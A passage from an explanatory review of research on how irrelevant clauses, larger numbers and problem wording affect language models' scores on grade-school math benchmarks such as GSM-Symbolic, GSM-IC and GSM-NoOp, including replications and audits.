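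All the models saw the same 100 original problems, so something about those problems could also have lowered every model's score on the new versions relative to the originals. One possibility is that the originals had smaller numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that the range of numbers didn't increase significantly, but Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in the new versions were clearly larger.

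They therefore added a measure of number size to the formula, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the text. It rises by 1 when a number becomes ten times larger. For the toy problem, it rises from about 5.1 with the original numbers to 7.4 with 71, 47, 30 and 238. In Phi-2, each increase of 1 multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.76, so the change in the toy problem would cut the odds almost in half.

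After this adjustment, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models, but number size doesn't fully explain the drop in those four. For Gemma-2b, being a new version multiplied the odds of success by 0.42 before the adjustment and by 0.49 after it. The effect hardly changed, but the estimate was now just too uncertain to be significant. For Phi-3.5-mini, the change was larger, from 0.33 to 0.59, so number size may explain much of its drop.

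At level 1 of GSM-Ranges, the new numbers have as many digits as the old ones. On average, the nine models tested made only about 1.5 percentage points more errors on these problems than on the originals. GSM-Symbolic used different models and problems, so its 5-point drop isn't directly comparable. Still, the result fits the idea that larger numbers cause a good part of that drop.

### Different models, different weaknesses

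Długosz and colleagues gave the eight models with significant drops new sets of worked examples, with solutions in different formats. In two of the formats, the model had to write a short computer program that did the arithmetic, so the model itself only had to set up the calculation.

With these programs, Phi-2's drop disappeared. It solved 63.0 percent of the originals and 66.6 percent of the new versions in one format, and 66.0 and 63.8 percent in the other. Its drop had persisted when the solutions were in ordinary language, so its main weakness on the new versions was probably arithmetic. Phi-2's drop is also the clearest on GSM-Symbolic, since it was the largest in the repeat experiment and the only one that remained after the correction.

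Other models responded differently. Gemma-2b's drop disappeared when it had to list the given quantities and the quantity to find before solving the problem. Długosz and colleagues suggest that it had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to what. This is weak evidence, because Gemma-2b scored only between 11 and 21 percent in the two language formats. The scores of Gemma-2-9b and the mathematical model Mathstral dropped only with the standard examples, and number size explained little of these drops. The researchers see no better explanation for them than patterns learned in training, though they admit that the two models may just be very sensitive to format.

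Llama3-8b had trouble with the format itself. Its score on the original problems fell from 55 percent to 21 and 16 percent in the two new language formats, and many of its answers were blank. The final scores alone could be mistaken for evidence that it had stopped understanding the problems.

A single solution can also contain more than one kind of error. When a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model answered the new version of the toy problem, it added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted the total of 238 from 158, got −80, and wrote that the problem must contain a mistake. The addition error is one of computation, and the subtraction error is one of formulation. A calculator would have corrected only the addition, and the answer would still have been negative.

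Pattern-matching may therefore explain the drops in some models, but the results on problems with new names and numbers don't support it as a general explanation. These results also come mostly from small models. Długosz and colleagues tested no models with more than 27 billion parameters and none released after the original study. Among the stronger models in the 2024 study, o1-preview's score fell by about 3 points, GPT-4o's hardly changed and o1-mini's improved slightly. Irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect. In Ivanova and colleagues' analysis, all 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp than on the original problems.

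## Adding one irrelevant clause: GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp

Researchers were adding unneeded numbers to word problems to test computer programs years before ChatGPT appeared. In *A Meaning-based Statistical English Math Word Problem Solver*, Liang, Wong and colleagues (2018) argued that a program that solves problems mainly by matching patterns should struggle when a familiar problem also contains a number it doesn't need. Later studies repeat this reasoning.

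Researchers picked 136 problems that both their own program and the Illinois Math Solver answered correctly, and wrote 396 versions with an extra sentence. In one, Tom has 9 yellow balloons, Sara has 8 yellow balloons and Bob has 5 yellow flowers, and the question is how many yellow balloons they have in total. The Illinois solver added all three numbers and answered 22. It got only 28.5 percent of the altered problems right. The researchers' program, which compares each number's owner and object with those in the question, got 82.1 percent.

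The 100 percent is a result of how the researchers chose the problems, so some decline was likely with any new version. An extra number also makes a correct guess less likely. The researchers estimated that a program that guessed both the operation and the numbers would get about 13 percent of the original problems right and 5 percent of the altered ones. Neither effect comes close to explaining a fall of more than 70 points. But some of the altered problems were badly constructed, and Liang and colleagues traced 18 percent of their own program's errors to them.

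Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, found more direct evidence of surface matching. They tested small neural networks trained on at most a few thousand word problems, and deleted the question from each test problem, leaving only the story. With the questions included, the best network gave the expected answer to 82.2 percent of the problems in one collection and 88.7 percent in another. Without them, it still gave the expected answer to 64.4 and 77.7 percent, which it can't have done by working out what was being asked.

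A simpler network, which ignored word order, often relied on a single word, a very pure form of direct translation. It treated "every" as a signal to multiply, which gives the right total if John delivers 3 letters at every house and visits 8 houses. When the problem instead gave the total as 24 letters and asked for the number of houses, the network still multiplied 3 by 24 and got 72.

Patel and colleagues then wrote SVAMP, a set of 1,000 variations on 100 simple problems. The best network solved only 43.8 percent of them. Some variations add irrelevant information. For example, Jack has 142 pencils and gives 31 to Dorothy, and the new version mentions that Dorothy already had 50. Judging from the published figures, the best network solved about 26 percent of the 281 problems with added irrelevant information and about 28 percent of the 264 with added *relevant* information. (Some problems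 combine several variations, so the comparison is rough.) The network solved 78 percent of the problems with two numbers but 25 percent of those with three, so it apparently had trouble with any third number, whether or not the answer depended on it. A test with irrelevant clauses therefore needs a comparison with relevant ones, or it may only show that longer problems are harder.

### Bus rides and shoe sizes

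Shi and colleagues brought this kind of test to large language models in 2023 with GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context). They took 100 problems from GSM8K and inserted one irrelevant sentence just before the question. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets, so she needs 8 more. The researchers generated the extra sentences from templates, varying the topic, the person and the size of the number. They checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and left the answer unchanged.

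Their main model was code-davinci-002, released by OpenAI in 2022. With a chain of thought and one worked example, it solved 95.0 percent of the original problems and 72.4 percent of a sample of 4,000 altered ones. A second OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, fell from 80.0 to 68.4 percent. The table shows code-davinci-002's scores with different kinds of added sentence.

| What varied | Closer to the problem | Score | Further from the problem | Score |
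|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | A daily ride to the bus station | 63.1% | Someone's shoe size | 80.7% |
| Person | Jeanne's neighbour | 68.3% | Jack | 76.6% |
| Number | 8 | 70.2% | 5,000 | 74.6% |

The original score of 95.0 percent is inflated because Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. On unselected GSM8K problems, the same prompt scored 60.3 percent. As in the 2018 test, part of the decline may come from this selection. But the content of the added sentence clearly mattered. Sentences on the topic of the problem did much more harm than sentences about shoe sizes, and selection can't explain that difference because the researchers added both kinds to nearly the same set of problems.

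In the study, code-davinci-002 solved only 6 of the 100 problems in every version it saw, but this is a very strict standard. The sample contained an average of 40 versions of each problem, and a model with an independent 98 percent chance of solving each version would get all 40 right less than half the time (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45). The average score is a better guide to how badly the irrelevant sentences affected the model.

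Some of the errors don't involve the extra number. In one problem, Maria buys a bar of soap for $8 that lasts 2 months, so she spends $48 a year. The added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. When prompted to break the problem into smaller questions first, the model used the 10 and answered $960. With an ordinary chain of thought, it repeated the story, including the sentence about the neighbour, but then calculated as if a bar lasted one month instead of two, and answered 8 × 12 = $96. Checking only for misused numbers would miss this second error, which is more like those of the inattentive children in Marzocchi's experiments, who chose wrong procedures even when the irrelevant details contained no numbers.

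### Getting a model to leave the sentence out

Shi and colleagues tried several remedies with code-davinci-002, each of which raised its score with a chain of thought from 72.4 percent:

| Remedy | Score on altered problems |
|---|---|
| A worked example that contains an irrelevant sentence | 76.8% |
| An instruction saying that it may ignore irrelevant information | 77.8% |
| Both | 78.1% |
| 20 solutions to each problem, taking the most common answer | 88.1% |

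The instruction contains no mathematics, but adding it recovered about a quarter of the lost points, so some of the errors probably occurred because the models assumed that everything in the problem mattered. The example with an irrelevant sentence presumably conveys the same message, which would explain why using both helped little more than using one.

Taking the most common of 20 answers helped much more. The correct answer was among the 20 for 99.7 percent of the problems. Some correct answers will be lucky with that many attempts, but the model evidently could solve most of these problems with the irrelevant sentence in place. The sentence made the model less reliable, as very large numbers did with Gemma 2 2B, but the model could still set up the calculation.

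Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, asked LLaMA-2-70B-chat to rewrite each problem, keeping only the relevant and useful parts, and then to solve the rewritten version. This raised its accuracy from 51.7 to 61.3 percent on GSM-IC problems where the irrelevant sentence was on-topic, and by about 12 points where the sentence was drawn at random from the whole set. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant sentences brought no consistent improvement, unlike in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

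In one problem, Megan has 5 pieces of candy, and Mary has three times as many and then adds 10, which makes 25. The added detail is that Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. When the model solved the problem directly, it treated Max's books as candy, used the 1,000 in an equation and answered 328. When it rewrote the problem first, it left Max out and got 25.

The same model did the rewriting and the solving, so it could sometimes identify a sentence as irrelevant and still use it in a calculation. Weston and Sukhbaatar blame attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Attention tends to give some weight to a large part of the text, including parts that don't matter. In another of their experiments, trivia questions came with someone's opinion about the answer, which was sometimes wrong. The model scored 80.3 percent when it was given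 only the rewritten text and 74.5 percent when it was also given the original.

The poor problem solvers in Passolunghi's study could similarly pick out the relevant information but struggled to keep the rest out of memory. The causes may be quite different, but in both cases failing to ignore information is different from failing to see that it is irrelevant. Zhang, Huang and colleagues write in *GSM-Noise*, a more recent benchmark, that language models typically lack the ability to filter out irrelevant details before they reason. The rewriting experiment suggests that at least one model had some of that ability but didn't use it unless asked.

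### Five small kiwis

The sentences added in GSM-IC usually describe something separate from the problem, such as a neighbour's journey. Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced GSM-NoOp in 2024, alongside their tests with new names and numbers. Its added clauses often describe the things the solver has to count or price. "NoOp" stands for "no operation", because the clause shouldn't add a step to the calculation.

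In the best-known problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, though five of Sunday's kiwis are slightly undersized. The question is how many he has altogether. Small kiwis are still kiwis, so the answer is

44 + 58 + 88 = 190

Llama3-8B and the reasoning model o1-mini both subtracted the five small ones from Sunday's total:

88 − 5 = 83

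44 + 58 + 83 = 185

The arithmetic is correct, so the error is in how the model set up the calculation or in how it understood the situation. This case therefore doesn't fit Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that models score lower on altered problems mainly because of arithmetic errors.

It doesn't fit the other two published examples either. In one, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and some paper for $19, which comes to $291. The question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". OpenAI's o1-preview took 10 percent off everything and answered $261.90, which is what Liam would have paid last year.

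In the third example, someone buys 10 loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each, and plans to donate 3 loaves and 2 muffins. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins. The answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini both deducted the donated items and got $39. One of the two solutions correctly calculated that the loaves cost $90 and the muffins $30, but instead of subtracting one from the other, it then calculated the cost of what the buyer was "actually keeping".

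Mirzadeh and colleagues say that models commonly turn a statement about a discount into a multiplication, whatever the context. But they don't report what share of the wrong answers used the added clause. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), an attempt to repeat the test, points out that Mirzadeh and colleagues never released the problems. Other researchers therefore can't check the answers and count.

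### A clause that matters and a clause that doesn't

The extra clauses in Mirzadeh and colleagues' longer problems, such as the third rate in the phone call problem, do affect the answer, so these problems provide the comparison that SVAMP had shown to be necessary. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the 25 models. The plain problems are the GSM-Symbolic versions without an extra clause. The last column is the score with an irrelevant clause divided by the score on the plain problems.

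| Model | Plain | One relevant clause | Two relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause | Share of plain score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 | 22% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 | 25% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 | 66% |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 | 70% |
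| o1-preview | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 | 83% |

Adding a relevant clause made the text longer and usually added a step, but GPT-4o lost only 1 point and o1-preview did slightly better. With an irrelevant clause, GPT-4o lost 32 points and o1-preview lost 15, so extra length, steps and arithmetic can't explain the drop in these models. Longer problems were harder for Phi-3-mini, which lost 17 points with one relevant clause and 43 with two, but it lost 63 with a single irrelevant clause.

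Unlike these models, Patel and colleagues' 2021 network had about as much trouble with relevant additions as with irrelevant ones. GPT-4o could use an added clause correctly but often failed to ignore one that was irrelevant. A solver who followed the rule "use every number" would show the same pattern, because the rule works for the third phone rate and fails for the small kiwis.

The comparison is imperfect because the relevant and irrelevant clauses differ in wording and subject. A stricter test would keep the clause the same and change only the question. If the question were how many kiwis Oliver has left after throwing away the small ones, 185 would be right. Answering 190 to the original question and 185 to this one would show that the solver chose the calculation to fit the question.

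The paper's abstract reports performance drops of "up to 65%", the figure that most people quote. It refers to Phi-3-mini, which lost more points than any of the other 24 models. Phi-3-mini scored 83.7 percent on the full GSM8K test and 18.0 percent on GSM-NoOp, a drop of 65.7 percentage points. The plain versions in the table are a better baseline, because the researchers built GSM-NoOp from the same templates. Against that baseline, Phi-3-mini lost 62.7 points, or 78 percent of its score. The size of the drop depends far more on the model than on the baseline, since o1-preview lost only 15 points.

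Measuring losses in percentage points also makes newer models look worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that more recent models declined more than older ones. Phi-2, which is older and weaker than Phi-3-mini, fell 30 points, from 41.4 to 11.2 percent. That is half of Phi-3-mini's drop in points, but Phi-2 lost 73 percent of its original score, almost as large a share as Phi-3-mini lost. As a share of the original score, GPT-4o and the two o1 models, which were among the newest, had the smallest losses of all 25 models.

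According to the Los Angeles Times' *These Apple researchers just proved that AI bots can't think* (2024), Mehrdad Farajtabar, one of the researchers, publicly asked whether scaling data, models or compute could fundamentally solve the problem, and answered, "We don't think so!" Size alone made little difference within Google's Gemma 2 family, where the 9-billion-parameter model kept 28 percent of its plain score and the 27-billion-parameter model kept 34 percent. But o1-preview kept 83 percent, so even in 2024 the size of the drop depended heavily on how developers had built and trained the model.

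### From the drop to surface matching

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as applying logical steps to reach a *novel* goal, a definition meant to exclude a solver that only remembers solutions or imitates steps it has seen. They believe the training data contained mostly problems with no unnecessary information. A model trained on such data would have learned to associate a phrase about a discount with multiplication, and a remark setting some items apart with subtraction.

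An irrelevant clause makes a problem look different from those in the training data but leaves its solution unchanged. A solver who understood the problem would ignore the clause, but the models carried out the operation that usually goes with it. Mirzadeh and colleagues infer that the models had also been choosing their steps on ordinary problems by resemblance to the training data, which happened to give the right answer there.

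They also took the lower scores with new names and numbers as evidence for this view. But Długosz and colleagues found significant drops of that kind in only 8 of 20 models, so the view now depends mostly on the results with irrelevant clauses. The premise about training data is plausible but untested. SVAMP and GSM-IC were both public by 2023, so the models may well have seen some problems with unneeded numbers in training.

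To support their argument, the researchers also changed the eight worked examples that the model usually sees before each question. In the first variation, the examples were eight versions of the same question, with different numbers and without the irrelevant clause. For the kiwi problem, the model would see eight similar stories about picking fruit on three days, each with a solution that adds up the three days. In the second, the examples were other GSM-NoOp problems, with solutions that ignored the irrelevant clause.

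| Model | Usual examples | Same question, no irrelevant clause | Other questions, each with an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 29.4% | 30.2% | 22.6% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 18.6% | 19.6% | 19.2% |
| Mistral-7b-v0.1 | 16.2% | 62.5% | 14.5% |
| Gemma2b | 4.7% | 48.3% | 3.1% |

The last column supports Mirzadeh and colleagues' view that the weakness is hard to fix with examples. None of these four models improved by more than a point when given examples of what to do with an irrelevant clause, though such examples had helped a little in GSM-IC. The researchers add that fine-tuning (further training on similar problems) is unlikely to be an easy fix either, but the fine-tuning experiment they report used relevant clauses, so it provides little evidence about irrelevant ones.

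The results with eight versions of the same question are harder to reconcile with surface matching. If a model chooses its steps by resemblance, eight near-copies of the problem in the prompt give it a very close match, and copying their steps would give the correct answer, 190 kiwis. Mistral-7b and Gemma2b apparently did something like this. Gemma2b had solved only 8.2 percent of the plain problems with the usual examples, so it is unlikely to have understood half of the harder ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues call these gains very notable but don't explain them.

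Phi-3-medium and Llama3-8b-instruct, by contrast, still got most of the problems wrong. If their errors were like the one in the kiwi problem, they were adding a step that none of the eight solutions contained. They may have been matching the clause to problems from their training, as Mirzadeh and colleagues believe, or they may have treated it as information the asker wanted them to use. The scores are consistent with both explanations. The surface-matching hypothesis is also broad enough to fit many results, since Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that models can match fairly abstract patterns of reasoning as well as words.

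The weakest step in the argument is therefore the inference that a model that used the clause didn't understand the problem. It assumes that anyone who understood the problem would ignore the clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't test people on the problems, and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* disputes that such clauses are usually irrelevant. As with the cousin's rate in the babysitting problem, someone might understand the problem about Oliver's kiwis and still follow the school convention of using every number. The solution that calculated $90 and $30 before turning to the donated loaves looks more like a case of following that convention than a failure to understand what loaves and muffins cost.

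The error on the inflation problem is harder to excuse, because the question asks what Liam should pay now and the clause is about last year. But one example can't show how common such errors are. Some of the missing evidence would be easy to get by adding an instruction to the GSM-NoOp prompt that the solver may ignore irrelevant information. Shi and colleagues' instruction to that effect recovered about a quarter of the loss on GSM-IC, and the standard GSM-NoOp prompt contained nothing like it. If GPT-4o still subtracted the small kiwis after reading such an instruction, it would be much harder to argue that the model was only following the conventions of school problems.

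## Whether the added clauses are really irrelevant

GSM-NoOp counts only 190 as correct for the kiwi problem. But if a sensible person could take the remark about small kiwis as a reason to leave them out, a model that answers 185 may have understood the story. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, call this semantic ambiguity, which means that a text has several valid interpretations and each leads to an answer. It differs from underspecification, where a necessary fact is missing, so nobody can work out the answer.

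### A replication with an audit

Mirzadeh and colleagues never released the GSM-NoOp problems, so anyone who wants to check them has to write new ones. Benjamin Sturgeon did this for *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, whose tests were run in March 2026. Sturgeon gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the three published GSM-NoOp examples as a guide to style, along with 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, ten from each of the 100 templates. For each problem, Opus had to write a plausible clause that contained a number but left the answer unchanged. After the malformed clauses were removed, 945 remained.

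Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then labelled each clause truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. GPT-5.5 labelled only 117 of the 945 (12 percent) truly irrelevant. The table shows some of its labels.

| Added clause | Decision | Sturgeon's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The store gives 15 percent off purchases of 50 or more anchors | Kept | The purchase is too small to qualify |
| Luis took 3 unpaid days off in February | Kept | The question is about a later total |
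| Four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls | Kept | No count changes |
| Three of Qasim's baskets turned out to be 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers | Removed | The points total may change |
| The items were on sale for €12 each last month | Removed | Either price might be valid |
| The same bags held 8 kg each last season | Removed | The problem now has two weights |

Sturgeon tested GPT-4o, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. All three did much worse with the full set of clauses than on the plain problems. Sturgeon describes the drop as almost exactly the same as in the original study, where GPT-4o lost 32 points. With the 117 clauses that passed the audit, scores dropped by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

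Sturgeon concludes that the models reasonably inferred that the extra information was there for a purpose, since the only apparent reason to mention that some of the fruit is small is to exclude it from the count.

### What the filter removed

The contrast is too large to be chance. If GPT-4o lost about 32 points on the full set, the added clauses led to roughly 300 fewer correct answers out of 945. A random selection of 117 clauses would account for about 37 of those, but a 2-point drop on 117 is only two or three answers. GPT-5.5 must therefore have removed nearly all the clauses that led GPT-4o to a different answer.

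A small effect could remain. If a model solves 95 percent of the plain problems, chance can move its score on 117 problems by about 4 points in either direction, so a measured drop of 2 points is compatible with a true drop of 6. The uncertainty is somewhat greater because some of the 117 problems come from the same template.

The two auditors agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.32, but this is less of a problem than it looks. Opus accepted 36 percent of the clauses and GPT-5.5 only 12 percent, so kappa couldn't exceed about 0.40 even if Opus accepted every clause that GPT-5.5 did. If Sturgeon's kappa refers to accepting or rejecting a clause, Opus accepted about 102 of GPT-5.5's 117, so the auditors differed mainly in how strict they were. The drops were also statistically indistinguishable from zero on the roughly 340 clauses that Opus accepted.

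A more serious problem is that both auditors are language models. If GPT-5.5 tends to misread the same clauses as GPT-4o, it would label them ambiguous or relevant, and the filter would remove the clauses needed for the test. The drop would then disappear even if every human reader found the removed clauses irrelevant.

Some of GPT-5.5's decisions look inconsistent. Last month's sale price normally doesn't affect today's price, and days off in February don't affect a later month, yet GPT-5.5 accepted the clause about days off and rejected the one about the old price. The clause about Qasim's baskets, however, clearly had to be removed. If three baskets were worth 2 points each instead of 3, the total is 3 points lower, so a model that subtracts those points is right and the answer key is wrong.

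Some of the accepted clauses are also hard to ignore. The discount on 50 anchors should mislead a solver that turns every discount into a multiplication, which Mirzadeh and colleagues describe as a common error. If many of the other accepted clauses are as tempting, the high scores are evidence that these three models don't simply multiply whenever they see a discount.

The 12 percent figure isn't a good estimate of how many of the original GSM-NoOp clauses were irrelevant. Opus was imitating three published examples whose relevance is open to dispute, which may have made its clauses more ambiguous. When asked to audit them, it rejected nearly two-thirds.

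The scoring may also have exaggerated the drop on ambiguous problems. Sturgeon, like the original study, took the last number in each response as the answer. A response of "190, or 185 without the small ones" would get no credit, even though it answers both readings.

### What an audit by people would add

Researchers could test whether the added clauses are ambiguous by giving people the altered problems, without mentioning any added clause, and recording their answers. This is better than asking people whether a clause is irrelevant, because the question itself would make them suspect that it might be. If 95 out of 100 competent adults say that Oliver has 190 kiwis, it is fair to count 185 as an error. If 40 of them say 185, the researchers should drop the problem or accept both answers. The same experiment would show how much the added clauses lower people's accuracy, which is the comparison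 missing from the studies of models.

No audit of this kind seems to exist for GSM-NoOp. Qu and Gomes came closest when they rebuilt the test in 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the clauses, and people checked a random subset. *DAGGER* (2026) describes a fuller check for a set of problems in Bangla. GPT-4.1 first confirmed that each distractor didn't change the answer, and then a native speaker with mathematical training reviewed the problem. A single expert can catch mistakes like the one about the baskets, but can't show how often ordinary readers would disagree.

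Li and colleagues came closer to the ideal. Their annotators worked through existing grade-school problems with distractors, and the researchers discarded any problems that people found ambiguous or interpreted differently. But they wanted the problems to test whether models can ask for a missing fact, so they didn't measure how much the distractors lowered accuracy.

Other versions of GSM-NoOp rely more on the model that writes the clauses. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to write a clause and insert it into each of 300 GSM8K problems, with instructions that the clause should seem relevant but not affect the reasoning. Opus had similar instructions in Sturgeon's replication, and most of the clauses it wrote failed the audit.

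### Sixty dollars or thirty-nine?

The alternative readings can differ a lot in quality, as two of the published GSM-NoOp problems show. In the first, someone buys 10 loaves at $9 and 10 muffins at $3, and the solver has to find the difference in cost "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins "from this purchase".

The case for $60 is that donating a loaf doesn't change what the buyer paid for it. The words "from this purchase" confirm that the buyer pays for the donated items too. If the question were about the cost of only the food the buyer keeps, it could easily have been worded that way.

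The case for $39 rests on the word "if". In a question, it usually introduces a condition that affects the answer, as in "How much do the loaves cost if we buy three fewer?" A buyer who charges donations to a separate budget might well want to compare the 7 remaining loaves with the 8 remaining muffins:

7 × 9 − 8 × 3 = 63 − 24 = 39

Sixty is the better answer to the question as written, but the models consistently calculated 39, which is the correct answer to a question someone might have meant to ask.

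The question in the inflation problem also seems conditional, since the solver must find what Liam should pay now for $291 of supplies, "assuming" that prices were 10 percent lower last year. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that the prices given are clearly current, so the answer is $291.

Someone determined to use the clause could suppose that the listed prices are last year's. Since those were 10 percent below today's, Liam would now pay

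291 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 323.33

This reading conflicts with the text, but it at least answers a question about the present. By contrast, o1-preview's answer of $261.90 was last year's total, and the model had labelled its first step as calculating last year's prices. Assuming that every detail matters can explain why the model used the 10 percent, but not why it gave last year's total as today's. The best defence of $261.90 is the very strained reading that "should pay" means a fair price without inflation.

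The wording of the kiwi problem also encourages the error. Oliver picks double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". A "but" after a quantity often introduces an exception to it. Putting the remark in a separate sentence, without "but", would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from that word.

### Why mention it?

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people can understand more than a speaker literally says because they expect the speaker to cooperate. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) lists Grice's four maxims of cooperation: give neither too little nor too much information, don't say what you believe is false or can't support, be relevant, and be clear. When a remark seems irrelevant, a listener who trusts the speaker looks for a way to make it relevant. For example, a reader told that some kiwis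 are small might decide that they don't count because nobody can sell them.

The school convention of using every number strengthens this expectation. If the pragmatic account of the errors is right, a solver who leaves out the small kiwis has understood the story and is trying to give the answer the asker wants.

This account is incomplete, because the maxim of relevance gives the reader a reason to look for a use for the number but doesn't supply one. A reader who finds no good use for it might equally decide that it is a trap, since pupils know that examiners set them. *Evaluating VQA in Vision Language Models using Cooperative Principles* (2026), which is about questions on images, calls a question "Grice-optimal" if a solver can answer it from the image without additional information. Adding redundant information makes the question less cooperative, but can also show whether a learner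 can pick out the relevant cues. Most of the Dutch pupils in Hickendorff's study evidently recognised that the number of countries in a cycling race was irrelevant.

The pragmatic account does fit one result from GSM-IC, that added sentences on the problem's topic cause more errors than sentences about shoe sizes. *DIMSUM* (2025) discusses a GSM-IC problem in which Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4, and her brother's shoe size is also given. The shoe size is so irrelevant that the text becomes awkward or even incoherent. A reader who looks for its point will find none and can ignore it. However, surface matching predicts the same result, because a sentence about money looks more like a step in a problem about money.

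Qu and Gomes compared their GSM-NoOp clauses with control clauses that had the same numbers and length but more neutral wording. The control clauses lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy by less, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that models just use every number. The drop in accuracy therefore depends partly on what the clause says about the number, as both surface matching and the pragmatic account would predict.

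They also traced the errors to the stage at which the model plans its operations. A small set of attention heads was responsible, some pushing towards the wrong plan and others against it. Strengthening those that pushed against it corrected about half of the failures. But a person who deliberately left out the small kiwis would also plan a different calculation, so finding the error at this stage doesn't show whether it came from misreading the story or from a guess about what the asker wanted.

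### Mathematics as communication

The pragmatic account requires models to be sensitive to how people use mathematical language to communicate. Boguraev and colleagues tested this in 2024 with equations that are logically equivalent but written in opposite orders. GPT-4o wrote a word problem for each version, and then had to recover the equation from the word problem alone. It recovered the original order 52 percent of the time and the reverse order 0.2 percent. The word problems therefore preserved information about the order of the equation, even though that order makes no difference to the arithmetic.

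In a second experiment, the researchers gave four smaller models ten mathematical rules and proofs with the expressions in every possible order, and measured the probability each model assigned to each version. The usual order was the most probable, or close to it, in nine of the ten. This held when the researchers reworded the examples and replaced the variable names with emojis, so the models hadn't just memorised particular texts.

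Boguraev and colleagues suggest that some apparent weaknesses of language models, including their sensitivity to superfluous information, may come from learning how people communicate. Their experiments support only the first part of the argument, that models pick up conventions that go beyond logic, and didn't test irrelevant clauses. We would also expect a model that has learned which sequences are common to prefer the usual order of a proof, whether or not it represents anyone's intentions.

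Direct evidence about instructions and examples is less favourable to the pragmatic account. If a model uses a clause only because it assumes that everything matters, telling it otherwise should help a lot. Shi and colleagues' instruction to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" recovered only about a quarter of the loss on GSM-IC, and a similar instruction did not consistently help Weston and Sukhbaatar's model. However, a solver who thinks the clause is relevant could follow such an instruction and still use the clause.

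Worked examples should be harder to misunderstand. A person who saw eight solutions that each ignored an odd remark would probably ignore the next one. The four small models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this way did not, which makes the pragmatic account less plausible for them. But Ivanova and colleagues point out that this result might also be evidence against pattern-matching, since the models failed to copy a pattern in the prompt. They too suggest telling models that some of the information may be irrelevant.

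### Small kiwis and rotten kiwis

A better test would use pairs of problems that differ only in whether the added clause matters. In one version of the kiwi problem, five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, so Oliver has 190. In the other, five were rotten and he threw them away, so he has 185. A solver that ignores every added clause would answer 190 both times and get the second version wrong.

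A solver that ignores every added clause would get a perfect score on Sturgeon's audited problems, so we can't use them to detect such a solver. GPT-4o probably doesn't ignore every added clause, since it did well on Mirzadeh and colleagues' problems with an extra relevant clause. But the pairs would test, on the same story, both whether a solver uses relevant clauses and whether it ignores irrelevant ones.

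The pairs alone don't distinguish surface matching from the pragmatic account. A solver that automatically subtracts anything the text sets apart would answer 185 to both versions, and so would one that understands the story but assumes every detail matters. To tell the two explanations apart, the researcher could repeat both problems with a note that some details may not affect the answer and that kiwis of any size count.

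| Solver | Small | Thrown away | Small, with note | Thrown away, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every added clause | 190 | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| Subtracts whatever the clause sets apart | 185 | 185 | 185 | 185 |
| Understands the story and takes the question literally | 190 | 185 | 190 | 185 |
| Understands the story but assumes that every detail matters | 185 | 185 | 190 | 185 |

Only the last solver changes its answer because of the note. The note has to be explicit about size, or a solver that interprets the question as excluding small kiwis would have no reason to change its answer.

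One pair wouldn't be enough, because a solver could pass by treating "threw away" as a keyword for subtraction and ignoring "smaller". The test also needs clauses in which the same keyword has no effect, such as "he nearly threw five away", where the answer is 190. It also needs tempting clauses with no reasonable second reading. Yang and colleagues' addition to the Weng problem is a good model, because Weng's pay for housecleaning clearly has nothing to do with what she earned from babysitting.

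Problems should be scored in pairs, with credit only when both answers are right, because a solver who ignores every added clause would get half of the individual problems right but none of the pairs. People should also solve the same problems, with and without the note. If many of them answer 185 to the problem about the small kiwis until they read the note, the question is at least partly at fault.

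## Varying the number and kind of distractors

Readers can disagree about whether Oliver's five small kiwis belong in the total. Researchers can avoid such disputes by having a program write each problem from its solution and then add quantities that can't affect it. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark GSM-DC (Grade School Math with Distracting Context) this way in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* GSM-DC adds up to fifteen irrelevant clauses to each problem, whereas GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp add one.

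### Irrelevant by construction

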